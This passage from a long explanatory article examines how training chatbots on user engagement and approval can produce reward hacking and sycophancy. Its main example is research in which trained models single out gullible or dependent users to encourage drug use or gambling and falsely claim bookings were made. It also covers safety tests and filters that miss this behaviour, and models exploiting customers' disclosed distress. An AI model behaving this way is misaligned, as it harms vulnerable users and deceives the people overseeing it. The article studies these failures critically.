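That 8.8% gain, from version 14, was the largest in breadth. The largest in depth was 19.4%, from version 13. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight public versions improved on both measures, but their appendix shows that breadth fell slightly for version 8, by an amount too small to distinguish from zero, so six improved on both. New features also contributed to the gains. Version 10 could send pictures without being asked, which the team considers the main reason for its 2.1% gain in breadth.

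Version 12 failed despite high reward scores on prompts from users' conversations. On those prompts, the reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. Among real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The training had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model scored highly with little basis. AI researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

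The team now treats a wide gap between the two figures as a warning and tries to keep the preference for a new version below 65%. It says versions 13 to 15 stayed within this limit, but the appendix lists 68.1% for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth. The limit is therefore a rule of thumb based on a handful of releases.

The team recognised version 12 as a failure because people used it less. A version that increased use by making lonely users more dependent would have looked like a success by the same measure.

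### Why Meta did not train directly on users' reactions

Nie and colleagues found that p(continue) and the thumbs-up classifier largely agreed with their main reward model about which versions were better. They still decided against using either as the reward in reinforcement learning, because they expected the chatbot to exploit several biases in the data.

People tend to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery, thanks and good-nights are common. A chatbot trained on those ratings can learn to flatter, as OpenAI had already found with ChatGPT. People also rarely reward a clarifying question, even when it leads to a better answer later, so the classifier scores long answers higher than questions. "Have you been sleeping?" might be the most useful thing the chatbot could write to the widow, but it would probably get no reward.

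Ratings also depend on the topic of the conversation. The share of positive reactions differed greatly between, for example, romantic role-play and requests for images, so a classifier could predict reactions well from the topic rather than the quality of the reply. The classifier also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the chat.

The team therefore used p(continue) and the thumbs-up classifier only as additional scores when ranking candidates for rejection sampling. This limits how far the chatbot can exploit them, but engagement still influenced the training, because the annotators chose the more engaging reply and the weekly tests compared versions by how much people used them.

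The reinforcement learning is designed to reward only the next reply, which makes a long-term strategy harder to learn. The chatbot gets no credit for writing something on Monday that brings the widow back on Thursday. But the A/B test does count her return, so a version that happened to have this effect would do better in it.

Nie and colleagues tracked engagement, refusals, tone, formatting, how closely replies followed the character's description, and performance on mathematics tests. They did not report loneliness, distress or time spent with other people, or give separate results for vulnerable users such as teenagers and people in crisis. Safety filters block replies that break Meta's rules, and each new version has to pass automated checks and a review by testers who try to provoke bad behaviour. These filters and checks would probably allow a reply that promises to be there every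 night.

Meta had already assigned users to versions at random, so asking both groups a few questions at the end of the week would have shown whether the more engaging version left people feeling better or worse, at least in the short term. The paper is strong evidence that a large company trained on private chats and selected for engagement, but it does not show whether doing so harmed anyone.

### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

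Another group at Meta did use a user reaction directly in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes work on Meta AI, the company's general assistant, where users can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart. Users gave hearts to about one reply in a thousand. The team preferred hearts to other signals partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. That is only a correlation, and people who already liked the assistant could have both given more hearts and kept using it.

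The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. Its average score predicted well which of ten earlier versions of the assistant would get more of them, with a correlation of 0.95. They then trained three versions that differed only in how much hearts counted, with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) throughout:

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" | Unsafe replies in safety tests |
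|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 0.72% | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to roughly 128. Achieving it lowered the helpfulness score by about 16%.

After training on users' heart reactions, the assistant wrote more cheerful replies with more exclamation marks, and it started saying goodbye. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often gave a heart as they left. The version trained with the most weight on hearts answered one user's gibberish with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

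Han and colleagues give an example of how this changes the reply to someone having a bad day. The baseline assistant offered to listen and ended with "What's on your mind?" The heart-trained version made the same offer, then said that tough times are temporary and listed sources of support. The researchers counted hearts but did not ask users whether the replies helped. It isn't obvious which reply is better for the widow. A list of services might help her more than another question, or it might make her feel that the chatbot was getting rid of her.

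Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, and sometimes marked down justified refusals. A signal like this therefore has the most effect in emotional conversations, where the quality of a reply is hardest to check independently.

Training on hearts made the assistant more likely to end conversations, whereas training on p(continue) would reward it for prolonging them. Knowing that a company "trains on user feedback" is therefore little help in judging the likely harm without knowing which feedback it uses. Companion app makers have reason to prefer longer conversations. *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*, the company's account of the 2026 model behind the companion apps Talkie and Xingye, reports that until mid-2024 MiniMax judged new models by how long users stayed with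 the app, how much time they spent on it and how many turns they took. These tests often took a week or more, and users attached to a character complained or switched back when its style changed.

MiniMax replaced much of this with a simulation in which AI models play both the character and the user for 100 turns while another model looks for faults. One fault is "AI Silence", a reply with no "hook" that invites the user to answer. The company built the test to agree closely with results from real users, so engagement still shapes the model even when no user takes part. A hook is ordinary good writing in an adventure story, but it can make it harder for a person who is trying to say good night to leave. The company also writes that it works to "continuously deepen emotional bonds" because it believes long-term use depends on them.

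### Learning from what users write next

Users also give feedback in words when they complain, correct a mistake or say thank you. Jin, Xu and colleagues classified user messages in WildChat for *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). In 26.5% of them, users repeated a request with a correction or some other hint about what they wanted. Only 1.25% contained praise. The researchers had a model use the corrections to rewrite its own unsatisfactory replies, then trained it to prefer the rewritten ones.

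Their other method uses a person's past conversations, which an AI model summarises in a "persona", a short description of what that person tends to like. The chatbot writes 64 replies to a new message, and the reward model scores each one using the persona. The chatbot is then trained to favour the highest-scoring reply over the lowest-scoring one. In a comparison with ChatGPT's original replies, an AI judge rated the trained model's replies better suited to the user 61.0% of the time. The figure was 52.7% after similar training without personas and 38.2% before any of this training.

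A persona resembles a chatbot's memory, but it is also used in training, which changes the model's weights so that it gets better at using such descriptions of users in general. The personas in the study mostly concerned style, such as whether someone wanted expert detail or short answers, and the reward model was a general one, not built to predict engagement. But the method would work equally well with the persona "recently widowed, lives alone, responds to reassurance". If the chatbot were rewarded for continued conversation, it would learn which replies keep such a person talking, without having to infer who was lonely.

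People's comments are also an unreliable guide to quality. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined WildChat and LMSYS, the latter a collection of chats from a site where people compare chatbots. In both collections, messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Some users praised the chatbot because it had agreed to an improper request, and in LMSYS many were encouraging it to break its safety rules. A company that trains on praised replies without filtering them would therefore include some that agreed to improper requests.

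Liu and colleagues then trained two small models to produce more of what users had praised and less of what they had criticised. One model improved. The other stayed about the same on a test of short questions and got worse on a harder test of longer, more realistic ones. In another experiment, they had a stronger model rewrite criticised replies using the user's criticism. Training on these rewrites helped with the short questions, but on the harder test it worked less well than training on fresh answers that the stronger model had written without the criticism.

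Later work is more encouraging about the data. *WildReward* (2026) describes reward models trained on feedback from real conversations, without paid annotators comparing replies. They matched or beat conventional reward models on standard tests, including some roughly ten times their size. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that needs no reward model. It takes the conversation, the reply and the user's next message, and corrects the model using the model's own interpretation of that message. Training on WildChat this way made models better at following instructions without weakening their other abilities.

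The difference may come partly from how carefully researchers select the feedback. Jin and colleagues gained only 2.5 points from unfiltered user-guided rewrites, but 23.4 points after a reward model removed the poor ones. The tests also matter because they mostly measure whether answers are correct and follow instructions, and feedback like "that formula is wrong" is useful information about both.

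Better filtering would not solve the widow's problem. If she writes "thank you, nobody else understands me", she may be describing her feelings accurately. A reward model trained on that message will get better at predicting her gratitude, but her gratitude can be a poor guide to whether the reply was good for her.

### How heavy users can dominate the data

All these methods learn more from people who chat more, unless the company prevents it. Suppose a service has 1,000 users, of whom 950 send 10 messages a week each (9,500 in total) and 50 send 400 each (20,000 in total). The 50 heavy users are 5% of the people but would supply about 68% of a random sample of messages. If the company takes at most 20 messages from each user, their share falls to 1,000 of 10,500, or just under 10%.

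Labelling each reply by whether the user continued the conversation also distorts the signal in favour of long conversations. A conversation with 40 replies gives 39 labels of "continued" and one of "stopped", so 97.5% of its replies look successful, compared with 75% in a conversation with four replies. A classifier can therefore predict the labels well by recognising the kind of conversation that tends to go on for hours, and it will give high scores to whatever the chatbot usually says in such conversations.

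The same problem can affect the A/B test. Suppose the 50 heavy users start sending 30% more messages and nobody else changes. The total rises from 29,500 to 35,500, a 20% gain in depth. Meta reported about the same gain for version 13, but the same average could result from most people chatting a little more or a few people chatting much more. Breadth is less sensitive to this problem because nobody can be active on more than seven days a week.

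Heavy users may well include lonely people, but they are not necessarily vulnerable, since someone practising English may also send 400 messages a week. Nie and colleagues list a sampling limit per character but none per user. Their rules also remove near-duplicates and balance long and short conversations, which would reduce the problem by an unknown amount.

Other developers have tackled it directly. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *InitGen*, worked on Xiaobu, an assistant from the phone maker OPPO with over 150 million monthly users. Their model suggests questions when someone opens the assistant, and it learns from which suggestions people click. Because very active users supply a disproportionate share of the clicks, the researchers group users by activity and give each group a weight:

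w = σ(average click rate − group's click rate) + 0.5

The click rates are in percentage points. If users click on 1% of suggestions on average and a very active group clicks on 3%, that group's records get a weight of 0.62 instead of 1. The weight always lies between 0.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues then multiply it by a second weight, for how reliable the feedback seems, and take the square root, which softens the adjustment further. This adjustment is too mild when use is very unequal. In the example with 1,000 users, even the most extreme weights the formula allows would leave the 50 heavy users with about 55% of the influence, if the second weight stayed at 1.

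A strict limit on the amount of training data from each person would be more effective and might improve the chatbot. Jin and colleagues compared training on 1,268 people, each with a few conversations, with training on a similar amount of data from just 10 heavy users. Training on the larger and more varied group produced the better model.

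## Why training on user approval can single out vulnerable users

A chatbot trained on user approval can learn to treat people differently, even if a limit on how much data each person supplies keeps a few heavy users from dominating the training. If one user likes blunt advice and another likes reassurance, the model gets the most approval by telling them apart and giving each what they like. People call this personalisation, and it is usually harmless. But some users give high ratings to replies that harm them. Training then favours harmful replies for those users and good replies for everyone else, and the model can get more approval by using any detail that helps tell the two groups apart.

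Williams and colleagues call the result feedback gaming, which means earning good ratings by influencing the person who rates instead of serving that person well. It can happen with paid annotators too, but a model generally has no information about the annotator judging its reply, so it can learn only the tricks that work on annotators on average. The widow's loneliness may predict how she will rate a reply herself, but it gives the model no information about an annotator comparing two replies to her message.

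### When a cue is good enough

An example with invented numbers shows when this pays. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 users, of whom 200 (2%) are gameable. Each user describes a harmful plan and hopes for a reaction. The chatbot can validate the plan or advise against it. Gameable users rate validation +1 and advice −1, and all other users do the reverse. If p is the chance that a given user is gameable, the average ratings are:

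validation: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

advice: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

Validation scores higher than advice on average only if p is above one half. When the chatbot knows nothing about a user, p is 0.02, so validation would average −0.96 and advice +0.96. A model that can't tell its users apart therefore does best by giving everyone good advice.

Now suppose that 60% of gameable users, and 1% of the others, say they trust the chatbot more than anyone they know. That makes 120 gameable users and 98 others, so among people who say this, p is 120/218, or about 55%, and validation is the better choice for winning approval. If 10% of the others say it instead of 1%, they number 980, p drops to about 11%, and advice is again much the better choice.

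| What the chatbot does | Users who get harmful validation | Share of positive ratings | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone against the plan | 0 | 98.0% | 0.960 |
| Validates users with the rarer cue (1% of others) | 218 | 98.2% | 0.964 |
| Validates users with the commoner cue (10% of others) | 1,100 | 89.4% | 0.788 |
| Validates exactly the gameable users | 200 | 100% | 1.000 |
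| Validates everyone | 10,000 | 2.0% | −0.960 |

Acting on the rarer cue raises the average rating by less than 0.005 points, too little for anyone watching the average to notice. Yet 218 people receive harmful encouragement, and 98 of them do not like it.

Weak cues also add up. If three cues each appear independently in 60% of gameable users and 10% of other users, a user who shows one cue has an 11% chance of being gameable, rising to 42% with two cues and 82% with all three. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening supplies many such cues, and a memory feature collects them. If gameable users also rate replies three times as often as other people, their ratings count three times as much in the data, and the break-even point for validation falls from 50% to 25%.

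No model carries out this calculation, but reinforcement learning over many conversations has much the same effect.

### How training magnifies a small advantage

A gap between +0.1 and −0.1, which is roughly what the rarer cue gives, may look too small to matter. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show why it can matter a great deal. They analyse an idealised form of reinforcement learning that raises the reward while penalising the model for moving too far from where it began. In that case the trained model's probability of giving a reply is:

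P_new = P_old × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the reward for the reply, β is how strongly the training favours high-reward replies, and Z rescales the probabilities so they add up to one. When β is small, training therefore makes a behaviour more common if replies that show it earn a higher average reward than replies that don't. Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with a user's false belief. In their experiments such reward gaps were common, and the model's behaviour shifted in every set-up they tried.

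The condition applies to each prompt separately, and a prompt can include everything the user has said so far. One round of training can therefore make a behaviour more common with one kind of user and rarer with another. Suppose the chatbot in the example starts out validating harmful plans 5% of the time with every user. For users who show the rarer cue, the rate rises to 28% with β at 10 and to 74% with β at 20. For everyone else, validation averages about −0.98 and so practically disappears. With β at 10, the overall rate falls from 5% to about 0.6%. The chatbot would appear much safer in a test on typical users, although one small group now gets the harmful reply more than five times as often as before.

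The formula also multiplies a reply's initial probability, so one defence may be to start with a model that almost never gives the harmful reply, which leaves little for training to amplify. However, Shapira and colleagues point out that under strong optimisation pressure, a few rare replies with very high rewards can become dominant, even where the behaviour earns less reward on average.

### The experiment with four simulated services

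Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would find such replies by itself. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small, openly available model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and placed it in four settings:

- In therapy-talk, a user describes a problem such as gambling, smoking or violent anger and wants to give in to it.
- In booking-assistance, a user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking. The booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see this.
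- In action-advice, a user who is unsure about trying something harmful for the first time asks what to do, makes a decision, and then rates the rest of the conversation.
- In political-questions, a user asks a question that reveals a political leaning.

Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 conversation openings, and no run used the same opening twice. A different model rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot towards the first group and away from the second, had it hold new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

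In the first experiments every user was gameable, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one therapy-talk conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wonders about taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to keep colleagues from noticing. In booking-assistance, the model claimed to have made bookings that didn't exist, carried on as if nothing had failed, or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for instance by bringing up the weather. In action-advice it left out the drawbacks of what the user was considering, and in political-questions it agreed with even the most extreme views.

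The researchers partly scripted the ratings. In the overspending version of therapy-talk, they told the rating model that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiment therefore cannot measure how many people reward harmful replies, but it does show how quickly a safety-trained model can find the replies that people reward, using only random variation in its own answers.

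Two of the settings also made harmful behavior easier than it would normally be. The booking assistant's instructions stated that users would not know about an error unless the assistant mentioned it. In action-advice, users who took the harmful action then enjoyed it, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

### Finding two users in a hundred

For the main experiment, the researchers returned to therapy-talk and mixed gameable and non-gameable users. Each conversation began with notes like those a memory feature might store, covering the user's age, job, history and character. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The independent users gave high ratings when the chatbot told them not to overspend.

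When gameable users made up 2% of the population, the trained model encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sound advice. Williams and colleagues found that changing gameable users' share of the population made almost no difference to how often they received harmful replies. They suspect that the number of examples matters more than the share, just as a model can learn to talk about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training data. The break-even arithmetic also suggests that rarity offers little protection. A written note that someone is gullible is a nearly perfect cue, so p is near one for that person however few such people there are.

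An obvious objection is that the notes gave the answer away. The researchers therefore ran four more versions, this time with gameable users making up half the population:

| What separated gameable users from the rest | Result |
|---|---|
| Their notes mentioned red things, other users' notes blue things | Harmful behaviour emerged faster than with the "gullible" notes |
| No notes, but clear hints in the first message | Also faster |
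| No notes, and only faint hints in the first message | The model struggled with one reply, but had no trouble with two |
| Identical openings, so only the later conversation could differ | Harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with others |

A favourite colour has nothing to do with vulnerability, so the colour result shows that a model can learn to single out users by a detail that merely correlates with their ratings. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may even have slowed the learning, because a safety-trained model tends to be more careful with someone described that way.

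The version with identical openings is closest to a chatbot meeting a stranger, but its result is less alarming once the mix of users is considered. With equal numbers of both kinds of user, 79% of those who got harmful replies were gameable. If the model gave harmful replies to each kind of user at the same rates in a population with 2% gameable users, that figure would be about 7%, and under the ratings in the example above, the harmful replies would lose far more approval than they gained. The researchers expected those rates to change with the mix of users. However, they showed targeting at 2% only with the traits written down, and targeting without written traits only at 50%. Showing it at 2% without written traits would have been stronger evidence.

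The researchers also repeated the training on three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion weights. Harmful behaviour rose considerably in these models too. The researchers regard these results as a lower bound because they spent less effort tuning the training for Gemma.

### Harm explained as help

The researchers then told a trained therapy-talk model to write out its reasoning in a private scratchpad before answering, which it had not done during training. They presented the same user twice, with different notes about him. He was a restaurant owner three days off methamphetamine, exhausted and afraid of losing his job. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned in its scratchpad that the drug would protect his income, and it encouraged him to take it. It listed the dangers of a relapse and suggested other ways to stay alert when the notes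 described him as willing to examine what his addiction did to his family.

In the scratchpads, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, the notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him, but only one of 20 answers advised against it. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, a term for how people build arguments to fit conclusions they have already reached. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found the same behavior in the same small model after reinforcement learning in five other settings.

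This is poor evidence that the model intended anything, because the instructions told it to keep asking why it held each goal, and a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer. In practice, though, a person who receives such advice will find it expressed as concern. They also can't check the advice by asking the chatbot whether it was sound, because the trained models defended their harmful replies when the researchers asked about them.

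### Why safety examples and filters did so little

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user ratings while removing the danger, and were surprised by how little these methods helped.

To reduce the harm, the researchers tried mixing in general safety training, using examples of safe and unsafe replies from two public collections. Even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data, harm fell only slightly in some settings and hardly at all in others. A likely reason is that a model can do well on both kinds of training by refusing the dangerous requests in the public collections while still encouraging a dependent user to gamble.

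The other was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. Williams and colleagues tried five versions of this filter:

- a plain question about whether the chatbot's replies were harmful;
- the same question with a long list of principles to apply;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, removing everything above 2;
- the plain question, with some of the harmful conversations kept as examples of what to avoid;
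- the harm score and the examples to avoid together.

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version did best everywhere, and combining two of them did not add up their benefits.

The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations, and by the end of the therapy-talk training it was removing almost all of them. The model still kept getting worse because it learned from the conversations that remained. If mildly bad replies regularly earn higher ratings than good ones, training makes the model's replies worse, and they can become worse than any in the data.

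The same could happen in the widow's conversations. "I'm glad you told me" is a kind reply. "I'm glad you told me, I think I understand you better than most people do" is a little worse, but no reasonable filter would remove it. If replies like the second regularly get more approval, training pushes the chatbot towards telling her that nobody else understands her. To prevent this, a company would have to make sure that, among the replies that pass the filter, slightly worse ones don't regularly get more approval than slightly better ones, which is far harder than removing the bad ones.

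The judge missed harm in both the booking-assistance and action-advice settings. In booking-assistance, it caught false claims that a booking had gone through, so the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The judge missed this even though the researchers had shown it the failed booking and told it that hiding an error counted as deception. They describe the result as a remedy backfiring. A traveller who is falsely told they have a ticket will find out at the airport at the latest, but one who has been talked out of the trip may never learn that anything went wrong.

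Newer AI judges have similar trouble. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges to distinguish ordinary sales talk from replies that exploited what a customer had disclosed about their situation. Judges working only from instructions averaged at most 62% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Detectors trained for the task reached 79% from the reply alone and 83% with the customer's message as well. Even these detectors missed more exploitation when the customer had disclosed a weakness than when the customer had said the opposite. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting someone about money worries takes many of the same words as exploiting those worries.

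### A trigger nobody planted

Williams and colleagues also ran standard safety tests on their trained models. Two measure sycophancy. One checks whether a chatbot changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and the other checks whether its feedback on a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics depends on whether the user likes the work. A third counts toxic sentences. Even when every user was gameable, the scores often barely changed. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy-talk model's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's. When the researchers added general safety data to the training, that model scored better than the original but remained about as harmful to the users it targeted.

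The tests missed the behaviour because nothing in them resembles a gameable user. A quiz question contains no note about a dependent patient, so the model answers as it would for users who are not gameable. The harmful behaviour depended on who seemed to be asking, but it was not limited to one task. A model trained only on action-advice also lied about bookings when tested on that task.

In computer security, a backdoor is a hidden trigger that switches a model from normal to harmful behaviour. Researchers usually study backdoors that someone plants on purpose, for example by adding a secret phrase to the training data. Williams and colleagues argue that personalisation can create one by accident. In their clearest case, a user who has never taken methamphetamine asks whether to start. The model warns against it, but recommends the drug enthusiastically when two lines are added describing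 the user as dependent on the chatbot and inclined to take its words as absolute truth.

The two behaviours look alike from outside, but they differ in ways that affect how they can be found. An attacker knows the secret phrase and could in principle be made to reveal it, whereas here nobody knows the trigger, including the company, and it may be a combination of ordinary remarks. Some people are also more likely than others to set it off. If a model has learned to associate "you're the only one I talk to" with a certain kind of rating, the widow triggers the behaviour when she truthfully describes her situation.

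When Williams and colleagues presented the work online, a reader asked whether a company could rerun its safety tests with each user's stored memory in place. The researchers thought this would be cheap enough to do from time to time and would probably catch some of the harmful behaviour, but not all of it. They also guessed that adding the traits of gameable users to the standard tests would make the scores much worse. The most revealing prompts are the ones the model was trained on, and in practice only the company has those, so outside testers can't use them.

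### How far the simulations carry over

The users in these experiments were all simulated. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not estimate how often it does, and that a small minority of real people rating in this way would be enough. They expect such a minority because people like having their views confirmed, rate replies before the consequences arrive, and cannot see everything the chatbot has done. A few may even reward harmful replies on purpose. This answer is fair but incomplete, because in the break-even example the minority must also be recognisable. In the 2% experiment, the researchers had made these users recognisable.

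They also argue that testing the idea on real people would be costly and could be unethical, because it would mean repeatedly releasing a model that might encourage someone's addiction. Instead, they point to a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human evaluators' feedback learned to mislead those evaluators about factual and programming questions. The study is good evidence that training can find weaknesses in real people's judgement. However, the stakes were low, and the models had no personal details about the evaluators.

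The conversations were very short. The model gave one reply in therapy-talk and two in booking-assistance and action-advice. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but the training became unstable and produced no more harm than the short version. They attribute this to their method and predict that better methods will make manipulation more effective. So far, we can learn little from the experiments about how a habit grows slowly over months, which seems to be the danger most relevant to the widow.

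The models were also small by today's standards. A larger model may be better at noticing that someone is lonely, but also better at recognising that a reply would hurt them, so it isn't obvious whether larger models would pose more or less risk.

Finally, the simulated rating was the whole reward except in the runs with added safety data, whereas Meta's training on hearts gave helpfulness and safety more weight. Han and colleagues think adjusting the weight on hearts is an effective way to limit problems such as the repeated farewells. This is reassuring about the typical user but less so about a small group, because, as the example above shows, an average can improve while the replies to a few people get worse.

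### Later evidence

The assumption that most needs support is that real people approve of replies that may harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tested it on more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. They used AI models to flag conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

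The researchers then looked at the rarer conversations that showed harm had actually occurred. Users who had adopted a false belief with the chatbot's encouragement still gave more thumbs up than average. Users who had, for example, sent a message the chatbot wrote for them gave far fewer, often because they already regretted it. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users notice quickly, but not false beliefs that users don't recognize as false.

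This is the best evidence so far from real users, but it has limitations. The ratings covered whole conversations, nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply, and users who leave ratings may not be typical. The study also compared types of conversation rather than types of user, so it supports the idea that harmful replies can win approval but doesn't show that vulnerable users reward them more than others do.

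Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit replies that take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the replies scored highest by a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection barely changed the share of harmful replies. A reward model trained for more than approval can apparently avoid making the problem worse, but this one did not reduce it.

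*RLHS* (2025) examines the delay between a rating and its consequences, again with simulated users. A chatbot in an online marketplace was trained on customers' immediate ratings. Their satisfaction rose throughout the training, but the real benefit to them fell until it was negative, partly because the chatbot claimed that products had features they lacked. When customers instead rated the chatbot after seeing a simulation of what followed, the benefit rose. The widow might take a year to notice that she has stopped ringing her sister, much longer than a shopper takes to find out that a television lacks the promised resolution.

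*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) is the closest thing to a replication. It adapts three of the original settings and lets the model infer from a user's writing style whether they are seeking validation or being cautious. It concludes that prior safety training can increase or reduce the harm that emerges, depending on how the setting is designed. This fits the mixed record of the remedies above and means that a good result in one setting is weak grounds for confidence in another.

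Tests that give newer models a hidden business goal show more clearly how they use a vulnerability the user has disclosed. Jiang and colleagues put such a goal in the instructions of 15 models, and it always favored the opposite of what the model would otherwise have recommended. In one case, an airline customer choosing between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher mentions that money is extremely tight. The model recommended the refund 20 times out of 20 without the goal, but with the goal it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight budget as the reason.

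Twelve of the 15 models used disclosed distress or money trouble in this way. Across the nine openly available models, the share of exploitative replies was 6.7 percentage points higher when users said "I feel very anxious about this" than when they said the opposite. The corresponding difference for money trouble was 10.4 points. For the newest Gemini model in the study, the figures were 19.4 and 21.6. Two newer GPT models behaved differently. GPT-5.4-mini often pushed the goal but used money trouble less than its opposite, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the goal.

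An instruction, not training on ratings, gave the models their motive here, so these results do not show that feedback gaming has happened in any commercial model. They do show that many current models can already use a customer's confession as leverage, which leaves less for a model to learn in training, and the GPT results show that the behaviour is avoidable. The most surprising result was that, among the openly available models, customers who said they had nobody to talk to fared no worse than customers with family and friends. But when a reply did use a customer's isolation, the most common tactic was to present the model as the one the customer could rely on.

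## When deployed chatbots were tuned to please or hold users

Experiments with simulated users can't show whether training for approval has changed a chatbot that people actually use. The best-documented real case is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days. OpenAI published two explanations, and reporters later interviewed its staff. Outsiders know much less about why some companion apps discourage users from leaving when they say goodbye, or what led to the conversations at issue in a growing number of lawsuits.

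### What OpenAI changed in GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once. These cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for the model, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

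OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Adding a reward can do this even if the main one stays exactly as it was. Suppose the widow writes that she wants to resign from her school tomorrow and move to a town where she knows nobody. One reply suggests waiting until the end of term, and another calls her brave. With invented numbers, the main reward gives the careful reply 1.0 and the flattering one 0.8, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. The careful reply wins if thumbs count for nothing, but loses if they make up 30% of the total:

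careful reply: 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.79

flattering reply: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.83

In this example the order flips once thumbs make up more than a quarter of the total.

The updated GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thinks users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Its early assessment is that each change in the update "may have played a part". It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first, simpler explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

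### Why the update passed its tests

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly covered potential harm by malicious users and bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health. A small number of users then tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it.

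The only warning came from OpenAI staff who chat with each new model before release, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model felt slightly off, but they mentioned its tone and style rather than sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite their concerns because its metrics were favourable, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the written instructions the model receives before a conversation, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

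OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, which it still considers useful because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. The new sycophancy tests are probably the most valuable of these changes. The promise to listen to testers will matter only if managers are willing to overrule good A/B test results, which they were already free to do in April.

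### The measure of who came back

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that by April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure. Engineers had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful for A/B testing. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

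The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH pushed too hard to keep conversations going and was too lavish with praise. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. In OpenAI's account the warning was weaker, as testers felt uneasy but did not identify sycophancy. The accounts are hard to reconcile fully, and the messages in that channel would show which is closer to the truth.

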